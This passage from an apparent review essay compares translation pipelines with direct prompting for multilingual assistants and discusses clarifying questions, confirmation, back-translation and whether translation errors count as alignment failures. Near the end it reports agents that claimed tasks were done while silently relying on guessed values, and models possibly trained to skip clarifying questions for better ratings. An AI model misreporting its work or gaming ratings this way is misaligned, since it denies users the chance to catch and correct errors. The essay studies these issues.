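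Chance can't explain the largest gains. In Malayalam question answering, the best configuration scored seven times as high as full pre-translation, though the scoring method probably contributed. The model had to copy its answer from a passage, and if the passage was in English, the researchers translated the answer back before comparing it with the Malayalam original. A correct answer could therefore lose marks for being worded differently. Russian, a language GPT-3.5 was familiar with, shows a similar gap.

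The results for individual parts of the prompt are more useful. In question answering, scores were higher in every language tested when the passage stayed in its original language. In summarisation, scores were higher with English instructions for Uzbek, Persian, Nepali and Azerbaijani. So a developer might do well to write standing instructions in English and leave the user's text untranslated.

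An Amazon study, *How and Where to Translate?* (Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), came closer to testing intent. It used 6,000 messages in each of Hindi and French, sorted into 80 intents such as setting a reminder. Five small models had to pick the right intent from a short list. The researchers never translated the user's message and varied only the language of the surrounding prompt, starting from English.

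No choice of prompt language suited every model. Putting the whole prompt in French lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 32.2% but raised BLOOMZ's, which was built for multilingual use, by 13.4%. The best model got only about 45% right in either language, partly because it had to copy the intent's description exactly for an answer to count. The study did not test the effect of translating the message.

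### Newer models, and a rule for choosing

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, compared direct prompting with translating each question into English first. They used exam questions in ten languages, and also trained a small program, the selector, to choose between the two answers. These are some of the results for DeepSeek V3.1:

| | Chinese | German | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Korean | All ten |
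|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 86.4% | 84.6% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 72.5% |
| Translated first | 86.0% | 85.5% | 84.4% | 79.2% | 61.6% | 84.8% | 81.7% |
| Selector | 86.8% | 86.0% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 63.7% | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| At least one answer right | 90.5% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 85.3% | 72.8% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

Translation made little difference in Chinese and German but helped a great deal in Yoruba. The Korean results are odd. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Korean. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had the same problem, rose from 36.7% to 77.6% when prompted in Korean to plan its reasoning first, so it could evidently process the questions. A fault in the plain Korean prompt, or in how the researchers extracted the answers, seems more likely. Without Korean, the average advantage of translation falls from 9.2 points to 4.9.

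The selector beat both fixed rules, but it was only 0.6 points better than always translating. A perfect selector would have gained 6.6 points, though some of that gain is luck, because two attempts at a multiple-choice question are more likely to include the right answer than one. The selector also had to see both answers before choosing, which roughly doubles the computation for each request. Asking the model which method to use did worse than always translating.

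The test probably favours translation because its questions were written in English and then translated into the other languages, so translating them back tends to restore the original wording. This can't happen with a Yoruba speaker's own request, which has no English original.

Kang and colleagues added an English translation to a maths problem only when their detector found signs in the model's output that it had misunderstood the problem. This raised the small Qwen3 4B's average accuracy in ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%, with translations for about 20% of the problems. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. In both cases the model still had the original problem, so it could use anything the translation missed.

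In *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026), the model did its own translating. Beibitkhan wrote 50 questions with parallel versions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian and gave them to eight models. Each model answered directly, and also under instructions to translate the question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness:

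| | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, via English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five English-first models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2% | 88.2% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2% | 79.2% | 81.3% | 75.3% | 79.7% |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Going through English helped the two Chinese models and slightly hurt the five strongest ones. With only 50 questions, differences of a point or two could easily be chance. Beibitkhan puts the overall drop outside English at 13.8 to 16.7 points, but a lot of that drop came from Aya Expanse, which often answered in Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh. The English-first models dropped only 4 to 5 points.

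This setup can't show what a good separate translator would add, because a model that misreads a Kazakh question will usually misread it when translating too. Averaged over all eight models, accuracy fell by 13.0 points in Kazakh and about 16 in Mongolian, while fluency fell by 11.0 points in Kazakh and about 12.5 in Mongolian. Many wrong answers therefore still read well, so users had little warning that they were wrong.

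### Why the answer depends on language, task and model

A simple model accounts for most of these results. Let *d* be the share of requests that the model gets right when it reads them directly, *e* the share it would get right from perfect English versions, and *t* the share whose important content survives translation. Ignoring lucky guesses, translating first is better when

t × e > d

Suppose DeepSeek would get 88% of the exam questions right in perfect English. It gets 39.0% right when asked directly in Yoruba, so a translator helps if it preserves more than 39.0 / 88 = 44% of the questions. In Chinese, where DeepSeek gets 86.4% right directly, the translator has to preserve more than 86.4 / 88 = 98%. Translation can therefore help most in the languages where translators are worst. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where translation's advantage was 14.2 points among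 the tenth of questions with the poorest translations, compared with 9.3 overall.

The task determines what a translation has to preserve. An exam question can lose its tone and still have the same answer, so *t* is high. The meaning of a polite Hindi refusal may survive translation much less often, so a translator that is good enough for exams could make a model worse at following intent. Translation can also hurt performance on questions about local culture, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which direct prompting did better on them. Translation has an extra advantage when a task needs English anyway, such as searching an English catalogue.

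The model matters because *d* keeps rising. A service that was right to translate Kazakh for an older model may do harm by translating it for GPT-5.2. The developer would have to repeat the comparison for each language with each new model.

### When the user speaks instead of typing

Jugalbandi's pipeline transcribes speech before translating it, so the tone of voice is lost before translation begins. Some newer models process the recording directly. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* tests whether they use information that a transcript leaves out. It compares four of these models with pipelines that transcribe the recording using OpenAI's Whisper and pass the text to a language model. All the tests involve transcription, and none involve translation.

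Where possible, the pipeline used the same language model as the speech model it was compared with, because otherwise a difference in answers might only show that one language model was better. The speech model Ultravox behaved much like its matched pipeline. When sorting news stories by topic, the two agreed almost perfectly (0.93, where 1 is complete agreement), and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio differed more from its pipeline, but the differences did not make it more accurate.

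Emotion and sarcasm should favour a model that can hear the speaker. The clips came from television shows:

| | News topics | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: Whisper and Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6% | 51.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Ultravox | 83.3% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5% | 30.2% | 61.0% |

The three open models (the last three rows) had the speaker's tone in their input but apparently made little use of it, since all three recognised emotion less well than a pipeline that had only the words. Gemini did better on sarcasm, so a speech model can have an advantage. All of these systems are older ones.

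Background noise also affected the pipelines less. When other voices were as loud as the speaker's, this pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on tasks that could be done from the words alone. Gemini lost 10.2 points at judging whether film reviews were positive, falling from 2.0 points ahead of the pipeline to 5.6 behind. Someone calling a farm helpline from a market may therefore be better off with the pipeline, unless her meaning depends on how she says it.

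### How the designs differ in practice

Accuracy isn't the only reason to prefer one design. A developer also has to find out what went wrong and put it right:

| | Translation pipeline | Direct prompting | Selective pre-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retained | Only what the English conveys | The whole message, though the model may not use all of it | The user's own words, if the developer leaves those parts alone |
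| Auditability | The developer can compare the stored original with the English | No intermediate text, unless the model writes out its reasoning | The developer can check the translated parts |
| Blame | Substitute a human translation; if the result is then right, the translator was probably at fault | Hard to tell a misreading from bad reasoning or bad writing | Change the language of one part at a time and see what helps |
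| Repair | Replace the translator without touching the model | Retrain or replace the model, or change the prompt | Switch the faulty part back to the original language |
| Language coverage | Every language the translator handles, plus speech recognition for voice | Languages the model reads and writes well | Languages the model reads well enough for the untranslated parts |

Being able to inspect and repair a pipeline helps a public service that has to cover small local languages, though someone still has to read both texts to find the errors. Failures of direct prompting are especially hard to trace, because a model that ignores word limits in Polish may have learned to do so from a bad translation in its training data that its developer never saw.

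### An experiment that would measure intent

Most of these studies count correct answers to exam questions and maths problems, which a model can get right without working out what someone wants. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models' scores on a multilingual maths test closely tracked their scores on an English one (correlation 0.94). Reasoning versions of models far outscored ordinary versions on such tests, but users comparing their answers on LMArena didn't prefer them to the same degree.

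Caciolai and colleagues did check agents' actions against a fixed goal, but their tasks began in English and they didn't compare direct prompting with a pipeline. A controlled experiment could do both, starting from people who have a goal of their own:

1. Recruit native speakers of several languages, some with little text online. Before writing anything to the assistant, each person records what result she wants and what must not happen. The assistant and the translators never see this.
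2. She writes or speaks the request as she normally would. Include plain requests that mean exactly what they say, so that a model can't score well by looking for hidden meanings everywhere.
3. Give the same model each request in four forms: the original, a machine translation, an expert human translation, and the original together with the machine translation. The model works in a simulated phone or office where mistakes do no harm, and attempts each request several times.
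4. The person who made the request judges the final result against the goal she recorded, without knowing which form the model received. Other speakers of her language separately judge whether the model obeyed the words.

Both designs should use the same model, because a pipeline with a strong English model might otherwise beat a weak multilingual model for reasons unrelated to translation. In the main comparison, the same expert translator should also translate every reply for the user, so that a badly translated answer doesn't count against the model's interpretation of the request. A second run could use each design's normal way of replying.

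The differences between the forms would then be fairly easy to interpret. If the human translation does better than the machine translation, the machine translation is losing something that a better one would keep. If the original does better than the human translation, the model is using something the expert translation lost, such as a noun that leaves open whether the user means one contact or several. If the original does worse, the model doesn't read the language well enough yet. The fourth form would show whether a model can benefit from the translation without being misled by its mistakes.

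Such a test would need about 1,000 requests per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference at the usual significance level. This assumes that direct prompting and machine translation give different results on 20% of requests, with only direct prompting right on 12% of all requests and only machine translation right on 8%. The researchers would also need to report how often the model asked a question first, because a model that asks about everything could match every recorded goal and still be tiresome to use.

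## When should the system ask, and what else prevents or repairs these errors?

An assistant that isn't sure what a user meant can act on its best guess or ask her. Let p be the probability that its reading is wrong, L the cost to her of a wrong act, and c the cost to her of a question. It should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose a wrong deletion is 20 times as bad for the user as being asked a question. Asking is then worthwhile when p is above 1/20, or 5%. If the assistant is only looking something up, and a wrong answer is twice as bad as being asked a question, the threshold rises to 50%.

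The agent in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this calculation. It estimates how well it would do by acting now and after each likely answer to a question, then asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When one answer settles the matter, the improvement is p × L.

One of their tests mixed guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1, with diagnosing an illness, where it was worth 10. When the penalty for asking was low, their method scored 14.14. The best version of a simpler rule, under which the model asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level, scored 11.49. Because that level doesn't change with the stakes, the model tends to ask too much about animals or too little about illnesses.

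### The risk the model can't see

Suppose a model receives a translated request to delete a contact and estimates a 2% chance that it has misunderstood the English. The expected loss from acting is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which is less than the loss from asking a question, so the model deletes the contact.

But suppose the translator also corrupts 5% of such requests badly enough to cause a wrong deletion, and that its errors are independent of the model's. The chance that something has gone wrong is

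1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%

The expected loss from acting is now about 1.4, so the model should ask. Its 2% may be a good estimate of its own errors, but the English text gives it no evidence of the translator's errors.

The developer could tell the model that the translator is wrong 5% of the time. The model would then ask before every deletion, which is better than never asking but still wasteful. It would do better if the translator could mark the doubtful requests. Suppose it marks 20 requests in every 100, and these include four of the five it has corrupted (the numbers are again invented). If a question always settles the matter, the costs over 100 requests are:

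| What the model takes into account | Questions | Wrong deletions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own 2% risk | 0 | 6.9 | 138 |
| The translator's average error rate | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Which requests are doubtful | 20 | 2.6 | 72 |

Translation errors are hard to mark reliably. Automatic quality scores barely tracked failures of tone and purpose in the strongest translators that Haznitrama and Oh tested. Details that the translation adds, such as a singular where the Mandarin left the number open, should be easier to mark, because grammar makes many of them predictable.

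### When the user can correct the mistake

Asking first is less valuable if the user can easily correct mistakes afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, account for later corrections when calculating the value of asking. In their household tasks, with a language model playing the user, their assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. When the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant calculated that asking first was often pointless.

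If restoring a deleted contact costs the user 2 instead of 20, the expected cost of acting at a 6.9% risk falls to about 0.14, and the assistant should go ahead. But a user can only correct a mistake she notices, and a translated reply may hide it. If she notices one wrong deletion in five, the average cost of a wrong deletion is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.4

The expected loss from acting is then about 1.13, so the assistant should ask after all. An undo button is therefore less useful to someone who reaches the assistant through a translator, unless the service also shows her clearly what it did.

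### The question has to be translated too

In a pipeline, the assistant's question and the user's answer both go through the translator. Let s be the chance that the assistant still does the wrong thing after asking. The rule becomes

(p − s) × L > c

With a total risk of 6.9%, asking is worthwhile only if s is below 1.9%. If the translator corrupts close to 5% of what the user writes, an open question that she answers in her own words may not meet that standard. Two buttons showing the contacts' names probably would, because her answer needs no translation.

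A system can also ask about specific words rather than the whole message. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a speech recognition system that marks doubtful words in a transcript, asks the speaker about them and uses the reply to correct the text. If Jugalbandi's recogniser marked "political science" as doubtful, the service could ask Vandna to repeat the subject in Hindi before translation began.

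Models don't reliably ask without a rule of this kind. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but rarely ask about it in practice. They ask even less when given retrieved documents, as in services like Jugalbandi. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models also ask too little as a conversation gets longer. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this, since the ordinary reasoning models in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests generally asked fewer questions as reasoning effort increased.

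There is less evidence from other languages, but it supports the same conclusion. *It Depends* (2025), a multilingual test of conversations in which a word could refer to several things, found that models often committed to one reading or covered them all instead of asking. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) measured how much models improve when vague questions about images are made explicit. Accuracy rose by 7.8 to 21.7 points in Korean and by 3.2 to 6.6 points in English. This suggests that a good clarifying question could help more in Korean, though the English questions came from different websites and may have been clearer to begin with.

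When the user only wants information, the assistant can sometimes answer without asking which meaning they intended. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) discusses giving one response that covers several readings. A student whose word could mean "grant" or "loan" could get a short answer about each, but this approach doesn't work for actions such as deleting contacts.

### The cost of asking too often

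In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 45 people listen to French passages and see a machine translation of each sentence into English. Participants could request a professional translation of any sentence before a program used the English to answer a question. A right answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for any professional translations requested, and a wrong answer lost 6.

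One group saw highlights on suspected errors. The program answered 70.0% of their questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for a group with no help, but their average final score was lower, at 38.5 against 46.9, because they lost points by replacing too many of the highlighted sentences. An assistant that asks about every doubtful word would likewise fix more errors, but the questions would burden users more than the errors did. The exact scores are imprecise because each group had only 15 people.

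Repeated questions may also become less effective, as people start tapping "yes" without reading. Each unnecessary question raises s in the formula, which is another reason for the assistant to save its questions for acts where a mistake would be serious.

### Passing on the original text

A developer can also reduce the risk before the system has to ask the user anything. The simplest change to a pipeline is to give the model the user's original sentence along with the English translation. A model that reads Hindi could then notice that the translation dropped a "not".

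Adding the original text helps only if the model reads the language well enough to catch the translator's mistakes, which is least likely in the languages where users most need a translator. The model might also rely on the fluent English when the two versions conflict. Kang and colleagues found that a model can benefit from having both versions of Swahili maths problems, but they started with the original and added English, so their results don't show how much a translation pipeline would gain by adding the original.

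### TART: a record that every agent can see

When several agents share a task, the first may be the only one that sees the original request. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a planner divides a request into steps for other agents. It focuses on plans that would fail the user even if those agents carried them out perfectly.

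They examined 80 cases in six low-resource languages where a system had succeeded in English and failed in the other language. They sorted the failures into five kinds, illustrated here with their examples:

| What the plan gets wrong | What the user asked | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | In Igbo, about an article on physics and society | Looked up a paper on ethics for autonomous machines |
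| Source | In German, for the latest year written in an image on a web page | Searched the page's text and got 2008 instead of 1927 |
| Time | In Yoruba, to compare a restaurant's menus on 22 March and 21 April | Used 20 April |
| Operation | In Kyrgyz, who was prime minister in April 1977 of the first place named in the Book of Esther | Searched the Book of Esther for a prime minister |
| Answer format | In Yoruba, for the name of a type of locomotive, "Berkshire" | Asked for supporting details, giving "Berkshire 2-8-4 steam locomotive" |

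Wrong operations were the most common of the five failure types for all three models in the main tests, and they made up a larger share of failures in languages with less text online.

The proposed remedy is TART (Taxonomy-Guided Actionable Representation). Before planning starts, a model fills in a short, structured English record of the request, with fields for entities, time limits, required sources, attachments, operations and the type of answer. The operations come from a fixed list of 12, such as "retrieve", "filter" and "compare". The planner gets the record along with the original request, and the record stays in the other agents' instructions throughout the task.

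One of their examples is a Hindi question asking which countries, according to the World Bank, had gross savings above 35% of GDP in every year from 2001 to 2010. The record comes out as:

- **Entities:** World Bank
- **Time:** 2001–2010, every year
- **Source:** World Bank
- **Attachment:** none
- **Operations:** retrieve, filter, format
- **Answer type:** list

The record keeps "every year", which a planner might easily lose, but it leaves out gross savings and the 35%, so an agent with only the record couldn't answer the question. TART therefore has some specification loss of its own and still depends on the original.

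The main test used 165 tasks in each of 11 languages. With GPT-5 mini, TART raised mean accuracy from 0.249 to 0.305, a gain of 5.6 percentage points, and accuracy rose in ten of the languages. A second TART run gained 4.7 points. But both runs share the same baseline scores in the published results, so a baseline score that was low by chance in some language would make both gains look too large.

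English improved too. In the first GPT-5 mini run it gained 4.9 points, and with Mistral Large 3 it gained 9.7, the most of any language for that model. Part of the benefit therefore has nothing to do with translation. Averaging the other languages together shows how little TART did to close the gap with English:

| | English, before and after | Other languages, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
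|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, first run | 38.8% → 43.6% | 23.5% → 29.1% | 15.3 → 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, second run | 38.8% → 40.6% | 23.5% → 28.4% | 15.3 → 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.1% → 38.8% | 18.0% → 23.3% | 11.1 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 29.7% → 33.3% | 18.3% → 21.8% | 11.4 → 11.5 |

The last two models worked in only six languages besides English. For Mistral, the gap widened. TART seems to be a good way to make agents plan more carefully in any language, but these results don't show that it repairs much of what is lost between languages.

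Some of the gain may also come from extra thinking. GPT-5 mini wrote the records at medium reasoning effort and did everything else at low effort, while the baseline had no record-writing step. But the contents of the record also appear to matter. In five languages, accuracy was 23.3% when the record had only entities, times and sources, 25.6% when it also had operations, and 28.7% when it was complete. The hardest tasks didn't improve overall. They take 13 steps on average, which leaves many chances for error even after a correct plan.

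### Alternative translations and fixed terms

A translator usually considers several versions of a sentence and passes on only the best one. If it passed on both "Delete my contact" and "Delete my contacts", the model could identify the ambiguity and ask about it.

Results from speech translation give some idea of how much the discarded versions could improve a translation. *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one. Translating the speech recogniser's first choice scored 32.9, while translating the best of its candidates scored 36.0. The second figure is an upper limit, because picking the best candidate required knowing the right answer. In a small test on 40 utterances per language, *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) had a model combine several translations into one. The combined translation beat the single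 best guess in every language tested, achieving 13% to 32% of the possible improvement.

Alternative translations don't help when they all contain the same mistake. If every version drops the "not", their agreement will make the model more confident in the wrong instruction.

Fixed term tables deal with a narrower problem. A developer lists the most important words, such as the names of government schemes, and gives each a set translation. A table that ties the student's Hindi word to "grant" would stop it from becoming "loan". Meta's researchers used such a list to keep names consistent across their simulated phones.

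The weakness is that many words need different translations in different sentences. *Enhancing Large Language Models' Machine Translation via Dynamic Focus Anchoring* (2025) describes a more flexible method, which points out ambiguous and specialist words to the translating model so that it can use the context.

### Confirming the action

Before deleting anything, the assistant could ask the Mandarin speaker in her own language, "Delete 2 contacts, Amy Chen and David Lin?" The number and names come from the address book, so the question describes what will happen, regardless of the wording of the English request. The rest of the message is always the same, so a person can translate it in advance. Confirmation can therefore catch errors by both the translator and the model, and it adds little new text that could be mistranslated.

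People using a second language may welcome being asked to confirm what they meant. *The effect of interaction language on preferences for communication repair strategies* (Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol, 2025) asked 99 people how voice assistants should recover from misunderstandings. Those speaking English as a second language preferred confirmation more strongly than those speaking their native Arabic. The study involved no translator, and it measured preferences, not how many errors people caught.

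Confirmation works best for a single act. An agent that is saving 13 apartments and emailing a broker would need to summarize its actions, and the user might not notice that one apartment is missing. Unlike a clarifying question, confirmation doesn't depend on the assistant noticing an ambiguity. The assistant can ask the user to confirm a deletion even when the request seems clear because the translator has removed the "not".

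### Translating the translation back

Back-translation shows the user her own request after it has gone into English and returned. She can check it without reading English, and the service needs no new technology. In Ki, Duh and Carpuat's *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish judged whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share. Each person judged 20 translations unaided, then again with one of four kinds of help:

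| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Highlights on suspected errors | 64.7% |
| A model's written assessment | 69.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 76.5% |

Half the translations were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last method might ask how long to stay at home and show "14 days" beside "4 days", drawing attention to an important detail. Its lead over plain back-translation could be due to chance. People were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, which is worrying when a bad one could lead to a wrong deletion.

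Ki and colleagues planted errors in otherwise good translations, then translated them back with Google Translate. Their results are therefore weak evidence about errors that disappear in back-translation, like the grant that became a loan and then a grant again. The same thing can happen with the Mandarin deletion request. If the translator turns it into "Delete my contacts", translating it back removes the plural, and the user sees her own sentence. She would approve it, and the assistant would delete both contacts. A message listing the two names would show her the mistake.

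Earlier studies of back-translation had mixed results. Ki and colleagues cite one in which it made people more confident but no more accurate, and another in which it helped people catch serious errors in medical settings.

### Repair by the user

According to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), people who talk through a translator already cope by repeating themselves, keeping to the same words, translating messages back and using the rest of the conversation to fill gaps. Some of these habits could also help an assistant. For example, a farmer who writes "Do not cancel my application. I want to keep it" gives the translator two chances to convey the point.

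Users first need some reason to suspect an error. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a museum study of 452 people, found that those who didn't know both languages often relied on machine translation too much, partly because they had no way to check it. Practice may not be enough to change this, since in Han and colleagues' experiment, people with only basic French got no better at choosing which sentences to replace. *Understanding and Being Understood* (Robertson and Díaz, 2022) recommends that services make the translation more visible and help both sides repair a breakdown together. For an assistant, that could mean telling the model that its input is a translation and telling the user when the assistant is unsure of the translation.

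Letting users edit the English themselves has drawbacks as well as benefits. In *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025) paired 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States with local English speakers to discuss housing. Some of the immigrants could edit the English translations of their messages, while others could only label each translation's quality for their partner to see. Editing gave the immigrants more control, and their pairs exchanged more information, but their conversations were shallower and the partners agreed less by the end.

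A similar label could warn an assistant that a request may be mistranslated, so that it asks before deleting anything. But the immigrants in the study spoke moderately good English. A farmer who reads no English couldn't judge the translation, so the service would have to show him the planned action instead.

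## Is a failure caused by translation an alignment failure?

Suppose the translator drops the "not" and the assistant cancels the farmer's pension application. How to prevent a repeat depends on what kind of failure this was. If the assistant wasn't trying to help him, its developer needs to change how it trains the model. If it was trying to help but had bad information, improving the translator would be more useful.

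### Trying to help and getting it wrong

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This describes the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, and teaching it more will make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Paul Christiano called this narrower sense of alignment "intent alignment".

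In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to get H what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. By the same reasoning, the assistant is aligned if H asked for oranges and a translator wrote "apples". On this view a translation error is a failure of competence, though hardly the assistant's, since even the most capable assistant would have bought apples.

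Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. Translation fits that description well, because research on how to stop an AI from pursuing its own goals is unlikely to improve the translation of Hindi negatives. The drawback of the narrow definition is that "only a competence problem" sounds minor, even though the farmer has lost his application either way.

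It is also hard to tell a misunderstanding from a different goal by watching what a system does. Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, trained a simulated robot arm on commands in English and machine-written Greek, with ten possible tasks in one scene. When the robot failed at an English command, it never completed any of the other tasks, but when it failed at a Greek command, it had completed one of them 82% of the time. For instance, when told in Greek to put the wine bottle on the cabinet, it put the bowl there eight times.

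The researchers attribute the robot's failures in Greek to misunderstanding, because it failed in much the same way when they deliberately gave it the wrong command. Someone who saw only the Greek runs might conclude instead that the robot wanted to move bowls. The comparison with English is weak, since it comes from one trained copy of the system, which succeeded about 96% of the time in English and so left only a handful of failures to examine. But the Greek result shows why we should be wary of inferring a motive from a mistake, even a competently executed one. Christiano himself says it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI.

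### The service the user relies on

The farmer never deals with the model alone. He deals with a service that has a model in it, and some researchers think that alignment claims should be about the service. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

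where M is the model, S is what the developer builds around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including who the users are. They imagine two medical services with the same model. One passes on a question about a drug interaction and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The services behave differently, so no test of the model alone can show whether either of them is aligned.

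Vishwarupe and colleagues don't discuss translators, but a translation layer seems to belong in S for the same reason a prompt or a tool does. If the same model serves Hindi speakers through a good translator and Igbo speakers through a poor one, the service may do what the Hindi speakers want and fail the Igbo speakers.

A system can also fail when each part has done its own job. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, asked GPT-4 for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and the image generator DALL-E drew them. In one attempt, the descriptions went from calm to slightly irritated to very angry, and DALL-E followed each one, but the pictures didn't show a clear progression. Similarly, a translator can produce good English by writing "contact" where the Mandarin left the number open, and a model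 that then deletes one contact has followed the instruction it received, though the user may have meant several.

The two views can be reconciled. *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026), a forum post, applies Christiano's definition to software on Boeing's 737 MAX. The software lowered the plane's nose when its sensors reported that the nose was too high. On two flights the sensors were wrong, and more than 300 people died. The post calls the software aligned but agrees with critics that the system including the sensors was not. It is a stretch to credit that software with motives, but a model can likewise be aligned when the system that includes its translator is not.

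Much of the dispute therefore goes away once people say what they are calling aligned, and with whom. They often don't. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of 281 papers, found recurring disconnects over both. The choice still affects what counts as evidence. A good benchmark score may support a claim about the model, but not a claim that a service does what Igbo speakers ask. None of the 16 benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited scores whether a system helps the user check its output, which someone relying on a translator badly needs.

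There has been a similar argument about AI safety. *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right for translation too. The model can't restore a "not" that the translation dropped, but training can affect whether it asks for clarification when the English looks odd.

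### Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

"What the user wants" can itself mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could follow. Mistranslating the farmer's request affects them differently:

| What the AI follows | What that means | What the mistranslation does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Replaces his instruction with another |
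| Expressed intentions | What he means by it | Misleads the model, unless the context gives the error away |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Leaves earlier records alone, but adds a false one if he doesn't notice the error |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Doesn't change them, but a mistranslated answer can misinform him |
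| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Doesn't change them, but can hide facts about his situation |
| Values | What the AI morally ought to do, as he or his society sees it | Doesn't change them, but can hide which society he lives in |

Gabriel writes that closing the gap between instructions and intentions may require knowledge of a person's culture and institutions. Closing that gap isn't enough after a mistranslation. If the translation wrongly says that a user wants to cancel a pension, even a model that is excellent at inferring intentions will infer the intentions of someone who wants to cancel it.

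The other rows suggest where a model might find evidence of a mistake. If the farmer has sent in documents every week, his behaviour doesn't fit a cancellation. A pension is also usually in a farmer's interest. But a model that gives that interest too much weight will argue with a farmer who has found a better scheme and really wants to cancel.

### Three cases where the verdicts differ

In the simplest case, the model receives "Cancel my pension application" and has no reason to doubt it. The model is aligned by Christiano's definition, even though the service as a whole has failed to do what the farmer wanted. Christiano adds that asking whether an assistant is aligned may not be meaningful if it can't recognise or communicate with H. He had very weak AIs in mind, but a bad enough translator puts a capable model in the same position.

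Suppose the English translation reads, "Cancel my pension application. What else do you need from me so that it goes through?" The two sentences conflict, but the model cancels the application without asking. Christiano expects an aligned assistant to weigh how much the decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying a question would be, but he allows that it may misjudge when to interrupt. So the model could be aligned but bad at deciding when to ask. It could also have learned that going ahead without asking earns better ratings.

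Su and Cardie lean towards the second explanation in *Knowing but Not Showing*. Most of the models they tested could identify 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions, but even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of them. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, so models learn not to express uncertainty. But most of the models also labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of that apparent recognition may be a tendency to answer yes. The results also come from old models.

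Newer agents vary widely in how often they consult the user. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the user holds back a detail the agent needs. The share of runs in which the agent consulted the user at least once ranged from 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.2% for OpenAI's Astra. Consulting the user didn't always mean asking for the detail. Of 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5, 22 asked for it, and the others included reports that the job was done, based on a guessed value. An agent that guesses without saying so takes away the user's chance to correct the guess, so it is hard to describe the agent as trying to do what she wants.

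Varying the stakes could separate poor judgement from indifference. A model that misjudges how much a clarifying question inconveniences the user should still ask more often when the request is about a pension than when it is about the weather. If it asks equally rarely in both cases, it probably isn't considering the user's wishes at all.

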